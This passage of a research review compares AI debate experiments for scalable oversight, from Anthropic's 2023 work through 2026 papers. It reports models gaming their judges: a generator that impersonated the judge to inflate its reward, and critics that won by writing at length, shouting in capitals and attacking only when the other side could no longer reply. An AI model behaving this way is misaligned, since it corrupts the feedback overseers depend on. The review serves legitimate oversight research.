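Radhakrishnan concluded that the protocol "shows promise, in a simple and constrained setting," and that this was enough for Anthropic to continue with other parts of the research agenda. Radhakrishnan identified the shortage of tasks and data as the biggest obstacle to better results, and wrote that training on more of both would greatly increase confidence in the findings.

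Radhakrishnan wanted to add tasks where the debater and judge differ in capability. Bowman hoped to move eventually to GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that experts in a field can answer but other scientists cannot, even with half an hour and a search engine. Models could not yet debate these questions well. GPT-4 with web search answered only 39% of them correctly.

The update also proposes debates with human judges, contests between models and human debaters, and an adversarial evaluation to test whether debate still works on the assumption that the models are already scheming against their supervisors. The 2023 experiments did not test this, since their dishonest debaters were instructed to argue for wrong answers.

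The proposal that bears most directly on Bowman's plan is a test of whether a judge's skill transfers to a new task. It has three stages:

1. Researchers train a debater and a judge together on a range of tasks with known answers, and check that the judge improves on held-out questions from the same tasks.
2. They freeze the judge and move to a task that it has never seen. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only for scoring.
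3. They continue to train a debater on the new task through self-play, probably using a separate copy of the model. If debate works as intended, the frozen judge's answers should become reliable as the debaters' arguments get stronger.

This is a much harder test than the one Radhakrishnan ran. Because the judge is frozen, any improvement during the last stage has to come from the debaters, an effect the 2023 data did not show. Freezing the judge also removes the protection that parallel training gave against judge hacking.

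## How later debate experiments compare

Anthropic's team mentioned a full paper on the 2023 experiments, but it seems never to have appeared. Papers from NYU and Google DeepMind published between 2024 and 2026 still cite the forum post, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Other researchers have since run several of the tests missing from the 2023 work. Each experiment changed something that Radhakrishnan had kept fixed, but the scores are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and judges differ.

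### Stronger debaters without training

Radhakrishnan found no clear link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, but Khan and colleagues found a strong one on the same task without training any debaters. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-N sampling and having debaters rewrite drafts after another model criticised them. The debaters earned Elo ratings in a tournament, and each then debated a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

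Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing wrong ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, only the gap between these ratings affects the judge's accuracy. Under the Elo formula, model judges' 76% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. In the tournament, the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. If training raises both ratings equally, accuracy stays the same, which may be what happened in the 2023 experiments.

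Another likely reason for the different results is that Radhakrishnan's debaters were too similar. They all used Claude 2, and the choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than anything else in Khan and colleagues' tournament. However, the link between debater skill and judge accuracy may weaken among the strongest debaters; *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes it as ambiguous at GPT-4's level.

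The trials with human judges suggest that the debaters still had a lot of room to improve. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a person chose the wrong answer, and the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because of badly chosen quotations. Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy. The judges had a good sense of when they were unsure, which supports allowing them to abstain. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

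### Tasks without a hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps when the debaters are more able than the judge but have no extra information. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, including QuALITY, only the debaters could read the article. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last task combined text with images. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and four models served as judges.

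Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but that is a low bar. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge that answers alone. On the hidden-article tasks it did for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. The results were mixed on the five text tasks with nothing hidden:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
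| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters. If those two judges are the best guide, debate helps little or not at all when the judge can see the whole problem. The 2023 judge's lead of almost 11 points over the blind judge is therefore weak evidence that debate can make up for a judge being less capable than the debaters.

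The judges also failed to use some good arguments. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The team suspected that ordinary fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, and that some training in judging would help. Radhakrishnan's results support this idea because the 2023 judge improved with practice.

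*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference for the other two. The score gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

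In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and their critics could choose a side. If the pattern holds more widely, the 2023 task suited debate, because the debaters had read the story and the verified quotations gave the judge something to check.

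### Training the debaters while the judge stays fixed

The 2023 results could not show whether training the debaters had helped, because the judge was learning too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a paper from NYU, separated the effect of training the debaters from that of training the judge. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, then left it unchanged while the debaters trained. Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time, even though the adviser was right only half the time.

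The debater was Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta. It first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. It then trained on its own debates with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two responses to the same prompt more likely. In each two-round debate, one side wrote two alternative speeches on each of its turns. The judge scored every resulting version of the debate, and each speech's reward *r* was the judge's average confidence in that side.

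Standard DPO records only which speech was better. The NYU version also uses the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the debater should prefer the first speech:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the judge's confidence is 0.8 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, the target is about 80%. If the figures are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is about 52%, so the debater learns little from a trivial difference. Training moves the debater's preference towards the target, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

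The team also tried a reward based on the logarithm of the judge's odds, like Radhakrishnan's. The debater trained this way won 42% of its debates against one trained on the judge's confidence itself. The loss was narrow, so the choice of reward probably doesn't explain the weak effect in 2023, although the training method was different.

On 433 hard QuALITY questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version trained only by imitation (p < 10⁻⁶). Accuracy rose on both easier and harder questions.

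The NYU debater's 82.5% win rate against its starting version corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points, compared with about 100 for Radhakrishnan's 2023 debaters. If the judge's accuracy rises in proportion to Elo, the 2023 debaters would have improved it by about 1.5 percentage points, too little to detect with 500 questions.

The NYU team also tested which parts of a debate help the judge. These are average accuracies over the course of training:

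| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by advisers who never see each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, by debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

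Most of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Replies add little, which is consistent with judges being equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. Radhakrishnan's single-statement format therefore probably didn't lower the judge's accuracy much.

In one-turn contests, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, and differ only in whether the model was trained to beat an opponent or to persuade the judge with no opponent. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debate-trained model than with any version of the consultancy-trained one. The difference was significant for all but the last consultancy version. Competition during training seems to improve a model's arguments even when the model never answers its opponent. This is encouraging for Radhakrishnan's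 design, which also trained debaters on single statements.

The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start, so some of the 4-point gain may reflect the judge seeing more of the story rather than better arguments. However, the debaters did not seem to rely on one judge's quirks, since their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For the consultancy models, the correlation was only 0.51.

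### Training for better answers

In an October 2024 talk, Michael noted that debate had so far made supervisors more accurate, but that the real aim is to train models to answer more accurately. The 2023 experiments could not test whether debate does this, because Radhakrishnan assigned the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, another Google DeepMind team, let the model choose its own answers to competition-style mathematics problems.

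One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned two roles. As the generator, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

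The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six favourable verdicts meant 0.75 for the generator and 0.25 for the critic. The team compared this method with training the generator without a critic and with training it on the correct answers, which served as an approximate upper limit.

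| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's feedback and the correct answers. The critic helped more after the generator's accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the generator kept its accuracy. This longer reliability matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

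Radhakrishnan dealt with the "at first glance" trick by training the judge on correct answers. In the 2026 experiment, the critic helped protect a judge that had no such training. This is encouraging for Bowman's plan to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, although the critic also needed restraining.

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the players. However, a short limit may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle mistake.

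In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in the runs without limits. Even with limits, the critic wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They can accept a critic that lies, because a deployed system would keep only the generator's first answer, but they still count the critic's judge hacking among the method's main drawbacks. Judge hacking might also be a problem in the frozen-judge test that Radhakrishnan proposed.

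It did appear in a similar experiment that another team published in July 2026, which used Qwen3-30B as generator and critic and a weaker judge. The generator's answers improved, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic spoke last, it sometimes agreed with a solution at first and attacked it only when the generator could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their own results differed partly because the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training.

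The July result also shows that a judge's accuracy and a generator's accuracy can move in opposite directions. A generator can still learn from a judge that is too harsh, as long as the judge rejects better solutions less often than worse ones. The 2023 judge's 77.7% accuracy is therefore only an indirect sign of how useful its feedback would be for training a model to answer questions.

Three smaller experiments by Kenton and colleagues bear on the 2023 design:

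- **Rebuttals.** Letting the generator answer the critic didn't help the normal judge. It did help a weakened judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words. Radhakrishnan's judge also answered without reasoning first, so a second round might have been useful, although the NYU results on QuALITY suggest otherwise.
- **Draws.** Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. This is a mildly bad sign for the Anthropic–NYU agenda, which counts on letting some debates end undecided.
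- **Honest critics.** The team rewarded one critic for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict. It made slow progress, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately. Knowing the truth was evidently easier than getting this judge to accept it, which is an argument for training the judge as well.

### Human and model judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, without being trained to debate and with no text hidden from the judges. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser did not improve it.

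Results varied among model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison between people and models is uneven because about half of the people started with a mistaken belief about the subject, which gave them more room to improve. When the researchers gave models mistaken beliefs half the time, two of the five larger models improved significantly, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

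Khan and colleagues had found that model judges exaggerate debate's advantage over consultancy. Here, results from several model judges would have missed a benefit that people did get. The rise Radhakrishnan measured with one Claude 2 judge is therefore a poor guide to how much the same debates would have helped a person.
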